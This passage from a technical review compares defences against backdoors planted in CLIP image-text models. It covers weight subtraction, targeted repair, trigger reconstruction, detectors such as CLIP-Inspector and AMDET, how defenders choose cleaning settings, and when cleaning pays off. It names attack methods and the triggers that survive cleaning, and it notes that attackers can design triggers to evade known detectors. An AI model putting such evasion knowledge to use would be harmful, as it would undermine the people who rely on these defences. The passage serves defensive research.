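| ViT-B/32, BadNet | 61.69 / 84.48 | 51.41 / 4.11 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 51.02 / 0.05 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 51.09 / 0.04 | 60.14 / 0.05 | 56.85 / 0.64 |
| ViT-B/32, SIG | 61.36 / 99.01 | 51.12 / 5.51 | 59.02 / 0.42 | 55.41 / 5.43 |
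| ViT-L/14, BadNet | 74.89 / 99.93 | 68.99 / 1.38 | 74.16 / 0.14 | 74.26 / 15.28 |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 69.29 / 0.27 | 74.25 / 0.19 | 73.68 / 1.20 |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 70.63 / 0.07 | 74.08 / 0.19 | 74.42 / 0.00 |
| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 74.83 / 99.97 | 70.56 / 73.63 | 72.67 / 0.14 | – |

With the real trigger, subtraction reduced every ASR in the table to less than 0.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points. None of the whole-model methods came this close to removing the trade-off. However, defenders don't usually have the trigger, and obtaining it is most of the difficulty.

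Reconstruction made the repair worse in most cases. On ViT-B/32, the accuracy loss grew from 0.9 to 5.8 points for Blended and from 2.3 to 6.0 for SIG. ViT-L/14 lost little accuracy, but the noise patch still had an ASR of 15.28%. BadCLIP has no result because DECREE does not find its trigger. InverTune's reconstruction produced a working stand-in for a BadCLIP backdoor, but neither paper combines it with weight subtraction.

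The search for the target also went wrong for the SIG backdoor on ViT-B/32. The suspect model labeled images with the reconstructed pattern "television", but so did OpenAI's original model, so the label came from an existing quirk rather than the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the true target, "banana", by checking which label's scores differed most between the two models. That comparison requires the clean original, and someone who has it might simply use it instead of repairing the suspect model.

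### How the researchers picked α

When they had the real trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues tried a range of values and picked the one that worked best on a separate set of ImageNet images, so they knew the attack success rate when choosing.

With a reconstructed trigger, they raised α until that trigger stopped working, then continued for about ten more steps, stopping early if accuracy fell below a fixed floor. They added the extra steps because the real trigger's ASR kept falling after the reconstructed trigger's ASR had reached zero. A defender can follow this rule without the real trigger, but developing it required measuring the real trigger's ASR.

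On ViT-B/32, the accuracy floor was 90% of the poisoned model's accuracy. For Blended and SIG, that is about 55.2%, and the repaired models ended at 55.56% and 55.41%. The floor, more than the backdoor, seems to have determined how much accuracy these models lost. On ViT-L/14, Abdelraheem and colleagues set the floor at 98%. They report that larger models allow a better trade-off but give no method for choosing the floor in advance.

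A small error in α matters little, at least with the real trigger. In the ImageNet classifier with the WaNet backdoor, changing α by 10% in either direction moved accuracy by less than a percentage point and hardly affected the ASR.

The fixed direction also makes the method more stable than gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the triggered pairs wrong. When the trigger was known, one or two epochs of gradient ascent could match subtraction, but further training often caused sharp drops in accuracy. With reconstructed triggers on ViT-B/32, gradient ascent left an ASR of 76.40% for Blended and 35.67% for WaNet.

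Subtraction also preserved accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The BadNet model scored 63.84% before cleaning, 63.89% after subtraction and 48.38% after CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP reduced accuracy even more here than on ImageNet.

### EftCLIP: choosing the cleaning data

A defender can also focus the fine-tuning data on labels that the backdoor may target. Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, propose EftCLIP, which compares the objects that a poisoned CLIP model detects in a picture with those that a separate segmentation model can locate. If CLIP detects an umbrella and the segmentation model finds none, "umbrella" may be a target label. EftCLIP gives the labels flagged by this comparison a larger share of the trusted pairs, then fine-tunes with CleanCLIP's settings.

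On OpenAI's CLIP with a BadNet backdoor, EftCLIP reached 58.20% accuracy and 13.87% ASR. Hossain and colleagues list 57.00% and 17.00% for CleanCLIP, the same figures Bansal and colleagues had published. If they reused these figures without rerunning CleanCLIP, the three-point difference in ASR is weak evidence that EftCLIP removes the backdoor better. Against the WaNet warp, EftCLIP left an ASR of 12.30% in a small model, whereas Bansal and colleagues had reported 0.1% for ordinary CleanCLIP on a similar model.

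A more basic problem is that the detection step needs images containing the trigger. Hossain and colleagues tested it on images to which they had added the real trigger, and it detected 87% to 90% of them. A defender's trusted images contain no triggers, so the backdoor would not make the two models disagree on them. The method could help someone who still has the poisoned training data, but not someone who has only downloaded the model.

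### CLIP-Inspector: a backdoor outside the encoders

Sometimes the defender knows where a backdoor must be. In one form of prompt tuning, a service provider leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the class captions to each image. A dishonest provider can plant a backdoor in this network. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs triggers for such models.

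For each candidate label, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint change to the whole image that raises the label's score above every other label's. It uses 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled images for this search. It then records how often the change works and how easily the optimiser found it, and flags the model if one label stands out from the rest by at least two standard deviations.

It judged 47 of 50 models correctly. It wrongly flagged a clean model that recognises aircraft types and missed two poisoned models, one for textures and one for satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute these errors to tasks whose classes are hard to tell apart. The test was easier than a real search in one respect. For models with at least 50 classes, the scan covered 50 candidate labels that always included the target, and for models with fewer classes it covered every label. A scan of 50 labels took just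 under an hour, so 1,000 labels could take most of a day.

To repair the model, Jindal and colleagues trained it on images with the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels. Averaged over five attacks and ten datasets, ASR fell from 84.37% to 6.10%, and accuracy rose from 80.61% to 80.82%. The trade-off vanished here, but under favourable conditions, since the defender had labelled images for the model's one task and the encoders were never at risk. Even so, the average ASR stayed slightly above the 5% that Verma and colleagues allow.

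### How much of the advantage comes from aiming?

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Abdelraheem and colleagues tuned the competing methods as carefully as their own. Sun and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at a single learning rate of 0.0000045. They also cut Perturb and Recover's peak learning rate to a sixth of the original, because the original settings did not reproduce the published performance on their larger set of trusted pairs. Abdelraheem and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate they had used to plant the backdoors.

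The lower rate in the first study may have made CleanCLIP look too weak, and the higher rate in the second may have made it look too destructive. Against the Blended overlay, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 52.36% in the first study and 0.05% in the second, though the studies used different encoders. In the second study, even the contrastive loss alone reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.05% while accuracy fell by almost ten points, so a milder run might well have removed that backdoor with less loss of accuracy.

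Results for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32 show how much this can matter. In Sun and colleagues' test, Perturb and Recover left an ASR of 76.37% at 50.82% accuracy, while InverTune left 0.17% at 54.83%. Singh and colleagues, using their own settings for Perturb and Recover, had reported 18.2% at 54.7%. The comparison is indirect because they cleaned a different poisoned model, but it suggests that InverTune's lead at equal accuracy is closer to 18 points than to 76. Retuning CleanCLIP had also more than halved the ASR that remained after cleaning a model poisoned with BadCLIP.

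A smaller doubt is that InverTune's higher accuracy may come partly from its data. It used ImageNet images, while the other methods used captioned web images, and the main test was ImageNet accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 ImageNet images can raise that score considerably, to above 70% in one of Sun and colleagues' own experiments. But InverTune's loss only preserves the old similarities and does not train the model on ImageNet labels. InverTune also leads on COCO, which suggests that familiar images are not the main reason for its higher accuracy.

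Targeting the repair therefore does seem to improve the trade-off, though by less than the published comparisons suggest. Neither study tests the hardest cases: the striped patch, triangles and watermark text that survived CleanCLIP, and the two-loss models from Verma and colleagues' search. Jindal and colleagues reconstructed working triggers for triangle and text backdoors in a fully fine-tuned CLIP encoder, which suggests that a targeted repair could at least find these backdoors, but they do not report repairing the models.

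## Choosing settings for a downloaded model that may or may not be poisoned

A defender who doesn't know the trigger still has to pick a learning rate, a distance threshold and a stopping point. Suppose an owner has downloaded a ResNet-50 CLIP of unknown history and has 250,000 trusted image-text pairs. The owner can always measure clean accuracy, but it is a poor guide to these settings. If the model contains the striped patch that Singh and colleagues introduced, accepting a loss of up to 5 points with CleanCLIP leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.3%. The owner learns more by first practising on a known backdoor and by trying to reconstruct a trigger. The owner also has to decide whether to clean at all, because cleaning lowers the accuracy of an unpoisoned model too.

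An owner who needs only a general-purpose model is better off downloading OpenAI's original ResNet-50 CLIP than cleaning a copy that may be poisoned. The original is more accurate on ImageNet than any of the poisoned copies that Singh and colleagues cleaned. Cleaning makes sense for a model that has something the original lacks, such as further training on medical images.

### Setting an accuracy budget

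With an accuracy budget, the owner decides how many points of clean accuracy to give up and then uses the strongest cleaning that stays within that limit. The table applies this rule to the five CleanCLIP runs on the striped patch, where the poisoned model starts at 57.6%:

| Budget | Strongest run within the budget | Accuracy lost | ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | None | – | 99.8% |
| 3 points | Rate 0.00002, batches of 512 | 3.0 points | 79.3% |
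| 5 points | Rate 0.00002, batches of 256 | 4.6 points | 62.3% |
| 8 points | Rate 0.00003, five epochs | 7.8 points | 16.8% |
| | or rate 0.00002, ten epochs | 7.9 points | 33.0% |

The budget determines how much of the backdoor remains, but the owner sees only the third column. At a budget of 8 points, "strongest" could mean either the highest learning rate, which leaves an ASR of 16.8%, or the largest permitted loss of accuracy, which leaves an ASR of 33.0%. The two resulting models differ in accuracy by 0.1 points, less than the sampling error of about 0.2 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

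The same limit on accuracy loss can also lead to different settings on different models. With its default threshold, Perturb and Recover lowered zero-shot accuracy by 4.6 points on the striped-patch model, 5.2 on the BadCLIP model and 5.3 on a healthy model. An owner willing to lose up to 5 points would therefore accept the default for the striped-patch model but weaken the cleaning for the BadCLIP model, even though these accuracy losses have little to do with how well either backdoor survives.

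A limit on accuracy loss works better as a safety net when another signal directs the repair. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with ordinary image classifiers. The defender has the training images but does not know whether any are poisoned. The method uses an independent CLIP model to check whether each label fits its image, and it also looks for images on which the classifier has suspiciously low loss. It then retrains the classifier on the images that look clean and makes it unlearn the suspicious ones, stopping early if clean accuracy falls below a fixed floor.

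On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this lowered the average attack success rate over eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. Because average accuracy rose, the accuracy floor probably had little effect on most runs. But when CLIP is cleaned, accuracy usually falls as the backdoor weakens, so the floor determines how far the cleaning goes.

Xu and colleagues also avoid tuning a separate cutoff for each attack by ranking the images and treating a fixed share at the extremes as suspicious. If the data are clean, the method still flags that share of images. The owner of a downloaded CLIP model cannot use the method without the model's training data.

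### Practising on a known backdoor

An owner can plant a backdoor in a similar model, try several cleaning settings on it while measuring the true attack success rate (ASR), and use the best setting on the suspect model. Singh and colleagues chose their settings this way, with the striped patch as the known backdoor.

This takes little computation. Planting the backdoor processed 2 million image-text pairs, and the five CleanCLIP runs processed another 7.5 million. Together that is less than 3% of one pass through OpenAI's 400 million training pairs. The pairs used to plant the backdoor don't have to be trusted, because the owner throws the practice model away.

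The next table shows how the reused settings performed across different triggers with the target "banana":

| Method and encoder | Backdoors | Clean accuracy after cleaning | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP, ResNet-50 | 8 | 52.9% to 53.8% | 0.0% to 62.3% |
| CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 7 | 54.6% to 55.2% | 0.1% to 91.4% |
| Perturb and Recover, ResNet-50 | 8 | 52.9% to 54.4% | 0.0% to 42.4% |
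| Perturb and Recover, ViT-B/32 | 7 | 54.4% to 56.1% | 0.0% to 50.1% |

An owner can predict the accuracy after cleaning to within a point or two, but not the ASR. The practice run can give a rough worst case for the ASR if the practice backdoor is hard to remove. In three of the four rows, the striped patch had the highest ASR of all the triggers. An owner who practised on the usual noise patch would see CleanCLIP leave an ASR of 14.5% and might accept that setting, although the same setting leaves 62.3% with the striped patch.

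Even the striped patch does not give a reliable upper limit on the ASR left after cleaning. With the target "strawberry" instead of "banana", CleanCLIP left an ASR of 72.9% on the same encoder. On ViT-B/32, three of the seven backdoors still had an ASR above the 62.3% measured during tuning. An owner should therefore test settings on the same encoder as the suspect model, with several triggers and targets, and judge each setting by its worst result.

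The model's unknown training is harder to imitate. An owner who practised only on models trained with the contrastive loss alone would expect far too good a result from cleaning a model trained with two losses, like the one that lost almost half its accuracy in Verma and colleagues' search.

Another option is to plant a known trigger in the suspect model itself and watch its ASR during cleaning. The test backdoor would then share the suspect model's training history, but it would not have been planted the same way as the attacker's. Removing it also would not show that other backdoors had gone. In a model with four backdoors, one round of Sun and colleagues' targeted repair left three with ASRs above 20%.

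### Keeping the last checkpoint

The owner can train to the end and keep the final model without knowing anything about the backdoor, but this only determines which checkpoint to keep. The owner still has to choose the learning rate and the number of epochs, which accounted for most of the difference in results in the striped-patch sweep.

The rule also fails for some models, such as Verma and colleagues' two-loss model, whose best checkpoint came from the middle of the run. A late fall in accuracy is one warning sign an owner can see, but Verma and colleagues do not test it as a stopping rule, and it would not show whether the ASR was also rising.

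### Tracking a reconstructed trigger

A reconstructed trigger gives the owner something closer to the missing ASR. The owner first finds a suspected target label and a stand-in trigger, as InverTune does, and measures how often the stand-in produces the target label before and after cleaning. Sun and colleagues compared their stand-ins with the real triggers on six poisoned ResNet-50 models:

| Attack | Success rate of the real trigger | Success rate of the stand-in |
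|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 87.73% | 83.73% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 90.21% |
| SIG | 82.57% | 76.38% |
| WaNet | 96.18% | 90.81% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 75.58% |
| BadCLIP | 98.36% | 89.72% |

Before cleaning, the stand-in's success rate was always 4 to 9 points below the real backdoor's. The two rates still may not fall together during cleaning, and a low stand-in rate can mislead the owner in several ways.

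The stand-in may be weak from the start, as the SIG stand-in was after a poor choice of weights in the reconstruction. An owner who didn't measure the attack success rate before cleaning might see a low rate afterward and conclude that the cleaning had worked.

The stand-in pattern may also belong to the wrong target. When Sun and colleagues deliberately repaired a model using the wrong target, "bee", the real trigger kept working on most images. An owner tracking the "bee" stand-in would probably have seen its success rate fall sharply, because the repair trained the model to ignore that pattern.

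A pattern that makes the model give the attacker's target label can work mainly through a weakness other than the backdoor. Sun and colleagues also tested the BadCLIP model using adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make the model answer "mushroom", in place of the reconstructed trigger. After they tuned the model to resist these images, the real trigger still had an ASR of 33.42%, compared with 0.49% when they used the reconstructed trigger.

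A check is most likely to mislead when the owner uses the same stand-in trigger to repair the model and to test it. Abdelraheem and colleagues saw a related problem with weight subtraction, where the reconstructed trigger stopped working before the real one did. CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover don't need a stand-in for training, so an owner can reserve it for testing. Rerunning the whole reconstruction on the cleaned model is also useful after any repair. If the search finds a new pattern that works on most images, a backdoor probably remains. Finding nothing is better evidence of a clean model than a low success rate for the old stand-in, but it applies only to the labels and kinds of pattern searched.

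### How researchers chose their own settings

Most published settings come from researchers who could see the true ASR for at least one backdoor:

| Work | Setting | How the researchers chose it | Use of the true ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Learning rate and checkpoint | Highest accuracy with an ASR of 5% or less | For every backdoor |
| Singh and colleagues, CleanCLIP | Learning rate, epochs, batch size | Sweep on the striped patch | For one backdoor |
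| Singh and colleagues, Perturb and Recover | Threshold τ | Match to CleanCLIP's accuracy on the striped patch | Indirect, through the CleanCLIP run |
| Xun and colleagues | Number of edited captions | A higher number for BadCLIP than for other attacks | Choice depended on the attack |
| Sun and colleagues | Weight β | One default for all attacks, compared with other values on BadCLIP | For one backdoor |
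| Abdelraheem and colleagues, real trigger | Scaling coefficient α | Best result on separate images | For every backdoor |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues, reconstructed trigger | Scaling coefficient α | Fixed number of steps after the stand-in stops working, with an accuracy floor | To design the rule |

An owner can best predict how well cleaning will work from results with reused settings. The settings for CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover were chosen partly using the striped patch. On the other seven ResNet-50 backdoors, which played no part in that choice, CleanCLIP left an average ASR of 32% and Perturb and Recover left 9%. An owner who copies the settings and faces a similar mix of triggers should expect results like these rather than those of the best checkpoints from a search that used the ASR.

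Sun and colleagues also compared weights for their trigger reconstruction by how often the resulting stand-in trigger worked. An owner could do the same on the suspect model and keep the trigger that works most often.

These rules work better together than alone. For the ResNet-50 in this example, the owner could find a strong enough setting on practice models, check that its accuracy loss is acceptable, keep the last checkpoint and then search the cleaned model for a trigger. If the loss is too large, rejecting the model or trying a targeted repair is better than weakening the cleaning until the accuracy is acceptable.

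### Looking for a backdoor before cleaning

An owner who tests for a backdoor before cleaning can avoid damaging a healthy model. InverTune's first two steps provide such a test, because the stand-ins worked on most images with the poisoned models and on almost none with the one healthy model that Sun and colleagues checked. But one healthy model is not enough to estimate how often the test gives a false alarm.

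CLIP-Inspector was evaluated in a larger test, where it judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Jindal and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.973, which means a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 97.3% of the time. Two older methods, adapted to the same models, scored 0.495 and 0.687, where 0.5 is chance. Both look for triggers that change few pixels, but most triggers in this test spread over the whole image. A detector can therefore fail because it was designed for a different kind of trigger.

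The owner's case is harder for two reasons. Jindal and colleagues designed the method for backdoors outside the encoders, although they found that it also detects backdoors inside them. It also requires a list of possible target labels, and a longer list makes false alarms more likely. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, at least one of 50 labels would cross the two-standard-deviation cutoff by chance in 68% of clean models, and at least one of 1,000 labels almost always would. Real scores may not follow this pattern. Jindal and colleagues suggest setting the cutoff on known models where possible, and an owner who scans 1,000 labels would need to set it again for the longer list.

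A backdoor can also be in the text encoder, where the trigger is a word instead of an image pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a detector for this case, called AMDET, in *Assimilation Matters*. They found that a trigger word makes the internal representations of all the words in a caption unusually similar, because the encoder's attention shifts to the trigger. AMDET inserts an artificial word into ordinary captions and optimises it to see whether it can produce this effect. The search takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card and needs no list of targets.

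AMDET reached an F1 score of 89.90% on 3,600 poisoned and healthy models. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoors found, so it does not show separately how often AMDET raises false alarms or misses backdoors. A detector that found 82% of backdoors with no false alarms would have about the same F1 as one that scored 90% on both measures.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

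Wang and colleagues also found features in OpenAI's official CLIP that behave like backdoors, though nobody planted them. AMDET is meant to distinguish these from planted backdoors by examining how its loss changes around the pattern it has found. Without such a filter, a detector could flag the official model, which most owners would treat as clean.

Image triggers can also arise by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions, a dataset used in many of the cleaning experiments, and in a popular model from OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP. Their code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, describes 798 similar images that share one caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. These images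 make up about 0.03% of the dataset, not far below the 0.05% that Verma and colleagues poisoned deliberately.

Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from the OpenCLIP model, a ResNet-50 like the one in this example. The trigger had an ASR of 98.8% on ImageNet images when they added the birthday-cake caption to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An owner who scanned only the standard classes might have missed the backdoor, because the true target was not among them.

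If the trusted pairs were a random sample of 250,000 from Conceptual Captions, they would include about 75 of the birthday-cake images. In an earlier experiment, only five poisoned pairs among 100,000 severely weakened CleanCLIP, so cleaning with such a sample could preserve this backdoor or even strengthen it.

Huang and colleagues screen the pairs by looking for isolated images. In the embedding space of a model trained on poisoned data, triggered images have fewer close neighbours than ordinary images. One of their scores compares an image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of its k nearest neighbours. If the first distance is 0.8 and the others are all 0.4, the score is 2, which marks the image as isolated. Their detectors can scan millions of pairs in 15 minutes on four data-centre graphics cards. They also flag harmless mistakes, such as placeholder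 images from dead links, but an owner loses little by discarding those.

### When cleaning without evidence pays

Suppose the owner has no detector and must decide whether to clean anyway. The answer depends on how much worse a successful attack is than an ordinary misclassification. Let K be that ratio. Cleaning pays when K is greater than

$$K^* = \frac{(1-p)\,h + p\,(1-q)\,a}{p\,q\,r}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model is poisoned, and *q* is the share of a poisoned model's inputs that carry the trigger. Cleaning lowers a healthy model's accuracy by *h* and a poisoned model's accuracy by *a*, and it lowers the poisoned model's ASR by *r*. For Perturb and Recover on the ResNet-50, *h* is 5.3 points. With the striped patch, *a* is 4.6 points and *r* is 57.4 points, since the ASR falls from 99.8% to 42.4%.

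Suppose a downloaded model has a 10% chance of being poisoned and 1% of inputs carry the trigger. Over 100,000 images, cleaning causes 5,300 extra errors if the model is not poisoned and about 4,550 if it is, or 5,225 on average. It prevents 574 successful attacks if the model is poisoned and none otherwise, or 57.4 on average. Cleaning is therefore worthwhile only if one successful attack is at least about 91 times as bad as one ordinary error (5,225 / 57.4).

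An owner sorting holiday photographs would probably not clean on these terms, while one filtering dangerous content might. The 10% and the 1% are assumptions for the example and not estimates of real attacks, and the result depends heavily on both:

| Chance that the model is poisoned | Trigger on 0.1% of inputs | Trigger on 1% | Trigger on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,200 | 920 | 92 |
| 10% | 910 | 91 | 9 |
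| 50% | 170 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 80 | 8 | 0.7 |

The calculation treats every prevented attack as a correct answer. The cleaned model may instead give the triggered image another wrong label, but accounting for this raises the break-even ratio by at most 1. The uncertainty in the ASR matters more. If the reduction in ASR were larger or smaller by one standard deviation of the repeated runs with the striped patch, the ratio would be 82 or 102.

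The cleaning method and the task also matter. The following ratios keep the 10% and 1% assumptions:

| Cleaning | Test | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb and Recover, striped patch | ImageNet | 91 |
| Perturb and Recover, average of the seven other ResNet-50 backdoors | ImageNet | 60 |
| Perturb and Recover, striped patch | COCO, top five captions | 36 |
| InverTune, BadCLIP with the correct target | ImageNet | 9 |
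| InverTune, BadCLIP with "bee" as the target | ImageNet | 38 |

The ratio is lower for retrieval because cleaning the healthy model lowered its COCO score by only 2.8 points, from 72.8% to 70.0%. The ratio is much lower still for InverTune because it barely changed a healthy model's accuracy. Even with a badly wrong guess about the target, InverTune has a better ratio than Perturb and Recover has against the striped patch, though the two methods were tested against different backdoors.

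The same reasoning can help an owner decide how much accuracy to give up. Suppose an attack is 100 times as bad as an error, and CleanCLIP lowers a healthy model's accuracy as much as it lowers the striped-patch model's. At learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00002, the expected benefit of cleaning is then smaller than the accuracy lost. At 0.00003, the benefit is slightly larger than the loss, because the backdoor weakens much more with this last increase. When a trigger is hard to remove, mild cleaning can therefore be worse than either strong cleaning or none.

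Running a detector changes the decision more than any of these adjustments. The CLIP-Inspector test used 50 models, which would fit ten datasets with four poisoned models and one clean model each. If so, CLIP-Inspector missed two of the 40 poisoned models (5%) and wrongly flagged one of the 10 clean ones (10%). At those rates, if 10% of downloaded models are poisoned, a flagged model has a 51% chance of being poisoned and an unflagged one has a 0.6% chance. With the striped patch and Perturb and Recover, the break-even ratio becomes about 17 for a flagged model and 1,500 for an unflagged one.

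For an owner who considers an attack 100 times as bad as an error, cleaning every model saves the equivalent of only 0.5 errors per 100 images on average, while cleaning only the flagged models saves about 4.5. The detector's error rates come from just 50 models of a different kind, and an attacker can design a trigger to avoid a known detector. But the detector would have to be much less accurate before cleaning every model became the better choice for this owner.
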